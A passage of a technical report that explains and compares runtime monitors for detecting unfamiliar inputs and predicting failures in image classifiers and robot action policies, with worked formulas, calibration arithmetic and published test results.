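An energy threshold of −2.5 separates the two inputs, but no threshold on the largest share can. Liu and colleagues give a real example. Their network was trained to sort small photographs of animals and vehicles. The largest share was 1.0 for one of those photographs and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

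They then set each threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of familiar images, and tested it on six sets of unfamiliar ones. On average, the softmax score missed 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy score missed 33%. But on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers, softmax had the better AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones across all thresholds.

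Ordinary training does not guarantee a gap in energy between familiar and unfamiliar images. Adding 3 to every raw score changes the energy but not the softmax shares, and the usual training objective depends only on those shares. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of familiar images. They also widened the gap by training the network further on a large collection of unrelated pictures from the web, which cut the average miss rate to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for a similar method based on softmax.

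Without such extra training, output scores do much worse on larger collections. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, the output scores they tried, including energy, missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

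Li, Lu and colleagues explain that these scores measure doubt about which label to choose. A familiar photograph that shows two objects produces a lot of doubt because either label would be right. When they compared such photographs with unfamiliar ones, the scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. In a warehouse, a parcel that looks half like a box and half like a bag could set off the alarm while an unfamiliar tyre goes undetected.

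### Distance from the training images

Other monitors store the internal features that a network computes for its training images, then measure how far a new image's features are from them.

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies. Write h for the new image's features, μ_c for the average features of training images with label c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and how they vary together. The distance to the nearest label is

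D(x) = min over c of √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, and a new image differs from the average by 1 in each. The first difference is ten standard deviations and the second is half of one. The Mahalanobis distance is √(10² + 0.5²), or about 10, and nearly all of it comes from the first feature. An ordinary distance would count the two differences equally.

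Averages describe a label badly when its images fall into separate groups, such as white mailers and brown ones. The nearest-neighbour score avoids averages. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes it, the 2024 paper being a review of such scores as well as a proposal, the score is the distance from the new image's features to the k-th closest stored example:

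D_k(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖

The SuperADD inspection system does much the same with small squares of an image and k = 1. A larger k gives some protection against a single bad example in the store. With k = 1, one tyre mislabelled as a bag would make every later tyre look familiar.

Both distances depend on which features the network learned. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

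Useless features can also obscure useful ones. In the ImageNet tests, Li, Lu and colleagues chose the combinations of features that best distinguished one set of unfamiliar images. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But combinations chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what will appear on the belt can't choose them in advance.

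### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The score is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the image x and the rebuilt version x̂:

R(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Engineers train the autoencoder only on familiar images and hope that it will rebuild anything else badly. But a network with enough capacity may also rebuild a tyre well, and a lens covered in mud produces a smooth grey image that is easy to rebuild.

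*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) combines reconstruction error with a model's uncertainty about its own predictions. Uncertainty alone was not reliable enough. On data from a mobile robot, the model seemed overconfident, and detection was also weaker. The paper therefore uses reconstruction error as the main signal.

A more ambitious approach is to train a generative model to estimate p(x), how probable an image is among the familiar ones, and flag improbable images. Li, Lu and colleagues show why even a perfect estimate may not give the best detector. Suppose the brightness of familiar images follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the brightness of unfamiliar images follows the same curve centred on 2. A detector based on a perfect model of the familiar images flags anything far from 0 in either direction,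 which gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. A crude rule that flags only bright images reaches 92.1%, but choosing it requires knowing that the unfamiliar images will be brighter.

### Disagreement among models

Another method trains several models on the same data from different random starting points and checks whether they agree. Let p̄ be the average of their shares and H the entropy, a measure of how evenly shares are spread. Then

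disagreement = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m)

where p_m are the shares from model m. Suppose two models choose between box and bag. If both answer 50:50, the average is 50:50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. The parcel is ambiguous and both models reflect that. If one model is certain of box and the other of bag, the average is again 50:50, but each model's own entropy is zero and the disagreement is 1 bit.

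Five models need about five times as much computing as one, and they can all make the same mistake. If none of them trained on tyres, all five may label a tyre as a soft bag. More training data can make this worse, because it makes the models agree more on all inputs, including those nothing like the training data. In a test by Li, Lu and colleagues, a related method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the familiar training set grew.

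### Measuring brightness and blur

Some monitors measure simple properties of the image without using the model. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, describe monitors for a Renault plant where a model checks photographs of rear-axle welds. The engineers altered test images step by step, found the brightness and blur at which the model's F1 score dropped sharply, and set the alarm limits there. The limits therefore reflect the conditions under which this model works, and an inspector can understand them.

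LNE, a French testing laboratory, evaluated the monitors on 11,000 images. They caught between 90% and 100% of the images with medium or heavy degradation, depending on the type of degradation. But between 21% and 32% of the alarms were for images with slight degradation or none. LNE compared the alarms with the condition of the images, so the figures don't measure how many wrong verdicts on welds the monitors would have prevented. Such a monitor also wouldn't flag a sharp, well-lit photograph of the wrong part.

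### Setting the threshold from past scores

Conformal calibration can set the threshold for any of these scores. Suppose engineers collect the scores of 99 harmless parcels, rank them from least to most unfamiliar, and put the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next harmless parcel comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places among the old ones. Only the top five places cause a false alarm, so the chance of one is at most 5%.

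In general, with n past scores and a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method doesn't need the scores to follow a bell curve. It does need enough of them, and a target of one false alarm in 1,000 takes at least 999 past scores.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 parcels the engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true rate will typically be between 3% and 7%. With 9,999 scores, it will usually be within about 0.2 percentage points of 5%. The scores also have to come from separate situations, not from consecutive frames of one parcel.

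Calibrating the monitor on harmless parcels does not limit its miss rate, because their scores contain no information about how tyres will score. A monitor that ignored the camera and gave every parcel a random score would pass the same calibration, with a false alarm rate of 5%, but would miss 95% of the tyres.

Engineers need examples of failures to bound the miss rate. They could take the scores of 99 parcels that the model got wrong and set the threshold at the fifth smallest. A new failure would then score below the threshold and be missed at most 5% of the time, provided it resembles those 99. The monitor will also reject harmless parcels that score above the threshold. If there are many of them because the score doesn't separate harmless parcels from failures, no other threshold will fix the problem.

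*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) likewise concludes that engineers can measure a learned detector's false alarm rate but can't put an absolute figure on its ability to detect inputs outside the intended use, because they have no representative sample of those inputs. They can, however, put a figure on detection for causes they know about. In the paper's example, a vehicle component is intended for use in Germany. If half of all uses outside its scope happen abroad, and a check detects 99% of those, the check alone catches 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of all out-of-scope uses.

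An unforeseen condition can also invalidate the false alarm bound. If the plant fits a new lamp, harmless parcels may all score above the old threshold, and the arm will stop for each of them. Recalibrating under the new lamp restores the bound, provided someone has checked that the model still works under it.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps to know the threat beforehand. They tested 24 monitors on image collections against nine threats, including new classes of object, blur, brightness changes and deliberate attacks. They set each monitor's threshold in four ways, with or without examples of the threat it would face, and with or without examples of the other eight.

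Thresholds worked best when they were set with familiar images and examples of the actual threat. Adding examples of the other eight threats did not make up for lacking the right ones, and it made performance worse when the engineers did have them. Dang and colleagues suggest that such a mixture spreads the scores too widely, because it contains both strange images that the network classifies correctly and near-normal ones that it gets wrong. This is a reason for a plant to calibrate on the faults its safety analysis has identified, such as a dimming lamp or dusty lens, and to be sceptical of a general library of odd pictures.

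### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar frames with a false alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 frames, it will raise about one true alarm and 500 false ones. If π is the share of unfamiliar frames, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is true is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

which here comes to about 0.2%. At ten frames a second, the truck would have a false alarm every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

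Benchmark scores don't show this problem. AUROC does not change with the share of unfamiliar images, and that share is usually far higher in test sets than in daily operation. Likewise, if degraded images are rarer on the production line than in LNE's test, a larger share of the weld monitors' alarms will be false.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by combining frames. Suppose the monitor stops the truck only after alarms on three frames in a row. If false alarms are independent from frame to frame, the chance of three in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The chance of catching an unfamiliar object that stays in view for all three frames is 0.95³, or about 86%. If one group of three frames in 10,000 contains an unfamiliar object, there are now about 1.5 false alarms for each true one.

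This calculation assumes that the frames are independent, but many false alarms have a cause that stays in view. A new poster on the wall looks as strange in the third frame as in the first. Even if only a tenth of false alarms have such a cause, the ratio rises from 1.5 to about 60. Misses can persist for the same reason, as they did for the worker carrying foam board, so extra frames may not help.

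Waiting for the third alarm instead of acting on the first also delays the response by a fifth of a second, and a truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 cm in that time.

Kaakai and Raffi give a different reason for monitoring over time. They say a single wrong prediction rarely causes an accident in a well-designed industrial system, because another part of the system catches it. A model that stays wrong for a while is more dangerous, since another part may fail in the meantime. They propose checking the recent past for warning signs, such as an output that keeps oscillating, and extrapolating trends a short way into the future. Their published results cover only the monitors that assess one image at a time.

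### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions?

Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would let through a model's mistakes on familiar ones. They conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it stops. The monitor would then target inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those the model gets wrong.

The experiments covered 27 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, with two networks for each. They compared six real monitors, along with the imagined perfect detector, and the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or to catch unfamiliar images. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of each internal feature across the training images and flags anything that falls outside it. It was clearly the best at catching errors, but not at catching unfamiliar images. A company that wants to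 catch errors could therefore choose the wrong monitor if it relied on results for detecting unfamiliar images.

The same change of target suggests a simple improvement, which is to leave out training images that the network itself misclassifies. These images tend to have unusual features, which widen the ranges that Outside-the-Box stores. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the precision of the alarms stayed at about 68%.

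In medical imaging, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) similarly found that scores based on features were better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, while scores based on the model's confidence were better for detecting wrong predictions.

The main reply is that nobody can label errors in advance for unforeseen conditions. A plant can list the mistakes its model made under last year's lamps, but not those it would make under a fault that has yet to occur. Tests of monitor thresholds by Dang and colleagues, including Guérin, support this. The monitors were designed to detect wrong predictions, but they still did worse when engineers had no examples of the threat in advance.

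The objection still holds despite the reply, because Guérin and colleagues don't ask for monitors that train on labelled errors. Their six monitors learned only from the network's training set. Engineers use labels when they evaluate a monitor, and at that stage they can count wrong predictions as well as unfamiliar images with little extra work.

Dario and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on their runway detector. The first measures an image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (here, how varied its pixel values are), and flags images whose values are at the extremes of the training set. The second works like Outside-the-Box and stores the network's internal values for correct detections only. The table restates their results as the share of the model's errors each monitor caught and the share of correct predictions it rejected.

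| Test images | Image properties: errors caught | Image properties: correct predictions rejected | Internal values: errors caught | Internal values: correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Heavy fog | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On the original images, the two monitors caught the same share of errors, but the one that used internal values rejected fewer than half as many correct predictions as the other. This supports Guérin and colleagues. Under heavy noise, the monitor that used internal values did worse than rejecting predictions at random, because it rejected 46% of the correct predictions and only 6% of the errors. A disturbance that disrupts the network also disrupts the internal values the monitor relies on.

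The image-property monitor caught nearly every error in heavy fog, but only because it rejected nearly every image. It can't distinguish good predictions from bad ones in heavy fog, but it does detect that conditions have changed, which may be enough if stopping in fog is acceptable. The monitor failed to detect frosted blur, presumably because this blur changes the four image properties too little.

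Dario and colleagues recommend using the monitors in sequence, checking image properties first and then internal values for whatever remains. They also add a rule-based check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended approach. On the original images, the three together caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct predictions. Dario and colleagues accept that monitors that reject so much are not ready for safety-critical use.

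*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check. Researchers first identify which internal features the landing model relies on to estimate position. During operation, a monitor discards a prediction if those features are absent, even when the image looks normal and the model is confident. A parcel robot could similarly reject a "box" if its network had found no box edges.

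### Limits on learning from familiar data

A better algorithm might seem able to solve all this, given enough familiar images. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined when that is possible. They require that as the number n of training examples grows, the algorithm's expected error should approach that of the best detector available to it:

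E[R(A(S))] − R* ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero

Here S is the training sample, which contains only familiar data, and A(S) is the detector that the algorithm builds from it. R is that detector's error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and R* is the lowest error that any detector of the permitted type could reach. The inequality must hold for every mixture in a stated collection.

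If the collection includes every possible mixture, no algorithm can meet the requirement. Suppose two warehouses have the same training images of cartons. In the first, the only unfamiliar objects are tyres. In the second, they are cartons that have new contents but look exactly like some of the old cartons, and they arrive in large numbers. The best detector would accept cartons with that look in the first warehouse but reject them in the second. Because the training images are the same, an algorithm builds the same detector for both, and more images of the old cartons wouldn't help it tell the two warehouses apart.

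Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look alike. For a standard type of neural network, they show that it can be learned in such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10²⁴¹ possible grey images of just 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades, so the theorem is little help in deciding how many photographs to take.

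The researchers report more encouraging results for unfamiliar images that clearly differ from the training set in both content and style. A tyre among cartons is closer to this case than a carton with a shifted load is. The researchers advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) think the existing theory is too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. When they relax the requirement that a single guarantee cover every case at the same rate, several of the negative results become positive. This matters for theory but is less useful to a manufacturer, who needs to know how much data is enough before learning which case applies.

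Larger models have not removed the limits in practice. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a very large vision model trained on images from across the internet. They trained a simple classifier on the model's features, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Ordinary scores are computed without the unfamiliar images, so the classifier had an unfair advantage, and no detector of that simple type could have done better with the same features. Its AUROC on a difficult set was still more than five percentage points short of perfect, and ordinary scores did worse.

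Li, Lu and colleagues also tried training networks on examples of unfamiliar objects. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classed bottles and cans as "other", but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, training a network to give low-confidence answers for unrelated pictures lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by more than ten percentage points. A parcel robot trained this way might flag more tyres as unfamiliar but misread more cartons in dim light.

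Recent results from robots are also modest. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used several unfamiliarity scores to predict which runs of a robot policy called π0.5 would fail. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Guessing gives 50%. On tasks the monitor had seen, the Mahalanobis distance reached 64% and a nearest-neighbour score reached 54%. On new tasks they reached 61% and 70%, with margins of 7 to 10 points, so it is uncertain whether their ranking changed.

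On a physical robot, the Mahalanobis distance scored 68% on both seen and unseen tasks with cubes. In a kitchen setting, its score fell from 78% on seen tasks to 63% on unseen ones. A monitor with a score of 63% that caught 63% of the failing runs would also interrupt 37% of the successful ones.

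## How can a failing robot policy be caught while it acts?

A policy can go wrong long after it receives its first image. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm fold a rope into a pretzel shape. In some runs they first twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it would bend. This change was not visible in the starting images and showed only after the arm had laid one end on the table and the rope moved back towards its old position.

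A monitor also has to allow for cases where more than one action is correct. An arm that must stack three blocks can start with any of them, so its policy may produce very different motions for the same image without failing.

Unfamiliar scenes also don't always lead to failure. In a simulated test by Agia, two mobile robots had to close a box whose size differed from those in the demonstrations. They succeeded in 41% of runs, but three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the images looked raised an alarm in every successful run.

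Many current policies plan a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out the first eight, take new images and plan another 16. The last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A monitor can therefore examine the plans as well as the images.

### Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain at the same time.

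For the observations, FIPER uses two small neural networks. Both receive the policy's internal summary of the camera images. The first network, g, has random weights that never change. Engineers train the second, f, to reproduce g's output on observations from successful runs. Since f has had no practice on anything else, its error tends to grow when the observations are new:

s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

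For the actions, the monitor asks the policy for many plans from the same observation, between 30 and 256 in these tests. It divides the space around the gripper into cells and counts how many plans put the gripper in each cell at a given future step. If p_c is the share of plans in cell c, the entropy at that step is

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Suppose half the plans head for one mug, half head for another 40 cm away, and each group falls in a single cell. The entropy is only 1 bit despite the distance, because the policy has two clear options. If the plans scatter evenly over 16 neighbouring cells, the entropy is 4 bits, even though the positions may be closer together. FIPER adds up the entropies for all steps in the plan.

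The monitor then sums each of the two scores over a window of recent plans. A window of one plan led to many false alarms in the tests, because one odd plan could set off the alarm. Adding up scores from the start of the run improved accuracy but delayed the alarm. Römer and colleagues conclude that such totals are higher for failing runs mainly because those runs last longer.

The tests of FIPER covered three simulated tasks and two real ones. They included changing the sizes of objects, moving targets, twisting or shifting the rope, and starting the chair from new positions. The monitor learned only from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The table gives alarm times as fractions of the longest run allowed.

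| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

On average, FIPER caught 92% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. If a factory policy failed in 50 of 1,000 runs, FIPER would catch 46 of the failures but also interrupt about 330 of the 950 successful runs, so only about one alarm in eight would indicate a real failure. False alarms may be rarer in ordinary production, because many of the test scenes had been altered. Even so, Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may be too low for an assembly line.

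The results may also slightly overstate performance. For both FIPER and the competing methods, the researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across these same five tasks. A plant with a new task would have to choose these settings without knowing which work best.

Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when either score was high. With a fixed threshold, this version caught 93% of failures and raised alarms earlier, at 20% of the maximum length, but it also flagged 57% of successful runs. They suggest it for settings where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

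### Thresholds that change during a run

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run. They may be low while an arm crosses empty space and higher while it grasps something. A fixed threshold must be above the normal peaks, so it can miss an abnormal score when scores are usually low.

FIPER's tests included a threshold that follows the normal pattern. Engineers calibrate it on successful runs:

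1. They split the runs into two groups.
2. They average the first group's scores at each step t, which gives a curve μ_t.
3. For each run in the second group, they find the largest deviation from that curve at any step.
4. They rank these deviations and use conformal calibration to choose one of them, k.

In its simplest form, the threshold at step t is

γ_t = μ_t + k

Suppose the second group has 19 runs and the target is at most 5% false alarms. The rule then selects the largest of the 19 deviations. If that deviation is 3, and the average score is 2 at step 10 and 6 at step 40, the thresholds at those steps are 5 and 9. A score of 7 would trigger an alarm at step 10 but not at step 40.

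The ranking uses only the worst moment from each run, so the 5% limit applies to a whole run rather than to each step, as long as new runs resemble the old ones.

A simpler method sets a limit for each step from the average and spread of the scores at that step. It offers no such guarantee, because every step adds another chance of a false alarm. With 30 independent steps and a 5% chance at each, 79% of successful runs would have at least one false alarm. Real scores change gradually, so the true figure would be lower. FIPER's best results came from this method.

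| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from each run's highest score | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Curve, from each run's largest deviation | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate limit at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The first two methods were supposed to keep false alarms between 1% and 10%, depending on the setting, but both exceeded that. Römer and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not cover altered scenes. They also used the same runs to train the network f and set the thresholds, which probably made normal scores lower than they would be on new runs.

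The real tasks also had too few calibration runs for most of the settings tested. Ten runs allow a guarantee of about 9% at best, and nine of the ten settings were stricter than that.

Time-dependent thresholds also rely on successful runs keeping to a similar schedule. If an arm drops a block and picks it up on the second try, every later step happens late, and the monitor compares each score with the wrong part of the threshold curve.

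### Plans that contradict each other

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, compares a policy's successive plans to check for erratic behaviour. For example, a policy might plan to pass a box on the left, then half a second later plan to pass it on the right. If it keeps switching, the arm may hit the box.

At each planning step, Sentinel asks the policy for a batch of plans and keeps the part that overlaps with the previous batch. It then measures the statistical distance D between the two batches over the shared moments. The score is the total so far:

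η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stayed below.

On the simulated box-closing task, this component, called STAC, caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 6% of successes across ordinary and altered boxes combined. But a policy can also fail without moving erratically, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44%.

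Sentinel therefore has a second component, a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images). It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making enough progress. In the tests with calm failures, the two components together caught 93% of failures, but false alarms rose by seven percentage points. Video was essential, since the model classed every successful run of the box-closing task as a failure when it received only a single image.

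Agia also tried Sentinel on a real mobile robot that pushed a chair under a table. The threshold came from ten successful runs, and the test used ten successful runs and ten failed ones.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

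Ten failures are too few for a firm estimate. A monitor that catches only 75% of failures would still catch all ten about once in 18 such tests. The model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer a question about a video. That is longer than its average alarm time here, so the alarm times probably exclude this delay. Agia argues that a slow answer is acceptable when a robot has merely stalled, and assigns the urgent cases to STAC.

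Römer and colleagues found STAC much less effective than Agia's team did. On recorded runs that Agia's team had published for the T-pushing task, Agia's team reports a balanced accuracy above 90%. Römer and colleagues measured 71% on the same task, with 49% of failures caught. The results may differ partly because Agia's team adds up inconsistency over the whole run, while Römer and colleagues used a window of 15 plans. If failing runs last longer, their totals will tend to be higher even when their plans are no more erratic. The figure from Agia's team may therefore overstate how well STAC can warn of a failure early.

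STAC did worst on the block-sorting task, where it caught 9% of failures. When a policy's plans are split between two blocks and then settle on one, the new plans differ from the old ones for a good reason. Consistency scores can't easily distinguish this change from the inconsistency of a failing policy.

### Lower computing costs

Generating dozens of plans at every step takes a lot of computing, especially with a large VLA. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found that STAC and FIPER's action score could not run in real time with 32 plans per step, even on a powerful graphics card, so they had to test both methods on recordings.

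Their own monitor compares only the plans that the policy makes anyway. It measures the average gap between the old and new gripper positions over the shared moments, then divides by how far the gripper moves in that time. A gap of 2 cm matters more when the arm is inserting a part than when it is swinging across a table. Since a policy may change its plan once for a good reason, the monitor smooths the result:

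new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × current gap

A single large gap adds only a tenth of its size, so the plans have to keep changing before the score becomes high.

Other researchers train a separate model to predict what the camera will record after the next actions. If the model predicts that the arm will lift a cup but the next image shows the cup still on the table, the monitor detects a mismatch. Seligmann and colleagues describe such monitors as computationally demanding and noisy when they work with images. This comparison also detects the problem only after the arm has moved. To stop the action beforehand, the monitor would have to detect the failure in the predicted image, but a model trained mostly on successful runs might wrongly predict success.

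### Signals from inside the policy

VLA-FAIL's second component reads the numbers inside the policy just before the policy outputs its actions. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between these internal features and those the policy produced on its training data.

Two adjustments make this work for a VLA. Many VLAs start from random noise and refine it into a plan, so their internal features vary even when the image stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues therefore always use the same noise when computing the score. They also calculate a separate distance for each future action in the plan, because the features for the next action and for one much later follow different patterns, and use the largest distance as the score. Before using the monitor, engineers have to run the policy once over its training data, which took about an hour.

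VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the internal features or the changing plans exceed their thresholds. In the study, it increased the time per plan from 136 to 139 milliseconds for one VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for the other.

Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening a drawer, with about 80 runs per policy. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every failing run gets a higher score than every successful one. Across the tasks, this area ranged from 86% to 100% for a VLA called X-VLA and from 63% to 96% for π0.5. On the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, it averaged 94% for X-VLA and 72% for π0.5.

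These percentages depend on how often each policy fails. If 70% of runs fail, a monitor that assigned random scores would get about 70%. The gap between the two policies may therefore reflect their failure rates as well as how well the monitor works.

Across all the tasks, combining the two signals was more dependable than using either alone, but it did not help on every task. On a kitchen task with π0.5, the changing plans alone scored 99%, the internal features alone 62%, and the two together 74%. The combination scored lower than the changing plans alone because an alarm from either signal counts, so it includes the false alarms of both.

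VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently does the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that stops and one that ignores its instructions. In tests by Fei and colleagues, a policy picked up alphabet soup when asked for tomato sauce. Such a policy may have familiar internal features and consistent plans. A monitor that compares the video with the instruction is more likely to detect the error.

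### Learning from recorded failures

FIPER, Sentinel and VLA-FAIL need no examples of failure. Another group of monitors learns from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures.

SAFE, as Rajaprakash and colleagues describe it, trains a small network on the VLA's internal features to estimate, at every step, the risk that the run will fail. Engineers then use successful runs to set a threshold that changes over time, much like FIPER's curve.

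VLA-Scope, by Zhu and colleagues, adds information about the robot's movements. It records how large the commands have been in each direction, how much they change from one step to the next, and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing. It combines these 14 numbers with a running average of the policy's internal features and a guess at what is unusual about the scene.

Zhu and colleagues tested this predictor on 1,400 simulated runs of OpenVLA in altered scenes, always on a task left out of training. After 60 of up to 220 actions, its AUROC was 85%, compared with 79% without the internal features. It also did better at this point than SAFE and another existing predictor, which Zhu and colleagues retrained on the same runs.

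Labelled failures let a monitor learn which anomalies point to failure in a given task. A jerky correction, for example, may be a bad sign in one task and normal in another. Engineers can also use the labels to estimate the share of failures the monitor misses. But the monitor may learn to recognise only the kinds of failure in its records.

The choice also depends on how easily a plant can collect failures. A policy that fails in 2% of its runs needs about 1,000 runs to produce 20 failures. Collecting that many is easy for a fleet like Amazon's Robin arms, which recorded tens of thousands of failed picks, but it may be expensive or dangerous for a new cell handling fragile parts.

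Little evidence shows which group works better, because these studies mostly compare a monitor with others of its own kind. FIPER and VLA-FAIL were tested against methods that learned without failures, while VLA-Scope and the monitor from Rajaprakash and colleagues were tested against methods that used them. The tasks, policies and measures also differ, so comparing the headline percentages would be misleading.

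### When the monitor itself meets unfamiliar conditions

A change of lighting or scene can upset these monitors too, just as it can upset one that checks single images.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested this by training and calibrating SAFE on ordinary runs, then using it in altered scenes. They also built SAFECAST, a version that adds deliberately altered runs to the data. For these runs, they placed distracting objects in the scene, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions, then let the policy perform the task again. For π0 on a real Franka arm, the training and calibration data consisted of 86 ordinary runs and 62 altered ones.

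The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for detecting failed runs. Each score is an average over settings that produce anywhere from few false alarms to very many.

| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 52.7 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 83.1 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| π0, real arm | 73.2 | 40.9 | 54.1 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 76.5 | 74.8 | 80.5 |

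SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four cases. On the real arm with π0, however, both had F1 scores well below that of a monitor that always sounds the alarm. Such a monitor would be unusable, and its F1 score is misleadingly high because F1 doesn't count successful runs correctly left alone. Still, SAFE's score of only 40.9% suggests that it missed many of the failing runs.

Averaging over so many settings also makes the results hard to apply. A factory would choose a setting with few false alarms, but the average includes settings that allow false alarms in most successful runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a figure they call ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm. Always predicting failure scores zero on their version instead of the usual 0.5, so these figures can't be compared with AUROC values from other studies.

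The altered runs help only if they resemble what the robot will encounter later. SAFECAST performed best in simulation when its data included both visual changes and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that SAFECAST may still fail under other changes, and that adding altered runs does not restore the formal guarantee on false alarms.

In one of their results, a monitor trained entirely in simulation, then calibrated on altered runs of the real robot, did better than one that used only the smaller set of real runs. Training in simulation could reduce a plant's costs, since simulated failures break nothing and engineers can produce as many as they need.

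Zhu and colleagues approached the problem differently. Before the robot moves, VLA-Scope examines the first image and the instruction and decides whether they are unfamiliar. It detected 85% of the altered scenes and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary ones. The detection rate depended heavily on the type of change:

| What changed | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Camera position | 100% |
| Arm's starting pose | 93.5% |
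| Background | 91% |
| Image noise | 89% |
| Wording of the instruction | 85% |
| Lighting | 72.5% |
| Layout of the objects | 61% |

The weak result for object layout matters because moving the target object caused some of the largest drops in success in Fei and colleagues' tests. VLA-Scope calculates a risk of failure only for scenes it has classed as unfamiliar, so if it misses a changed layout at the start, it gives no warning even if the run fails. The AUROC of 85% does not include these misses, because Zhu and colleagues tested the predictor on every altered run, whether or not the first check had flagged it.

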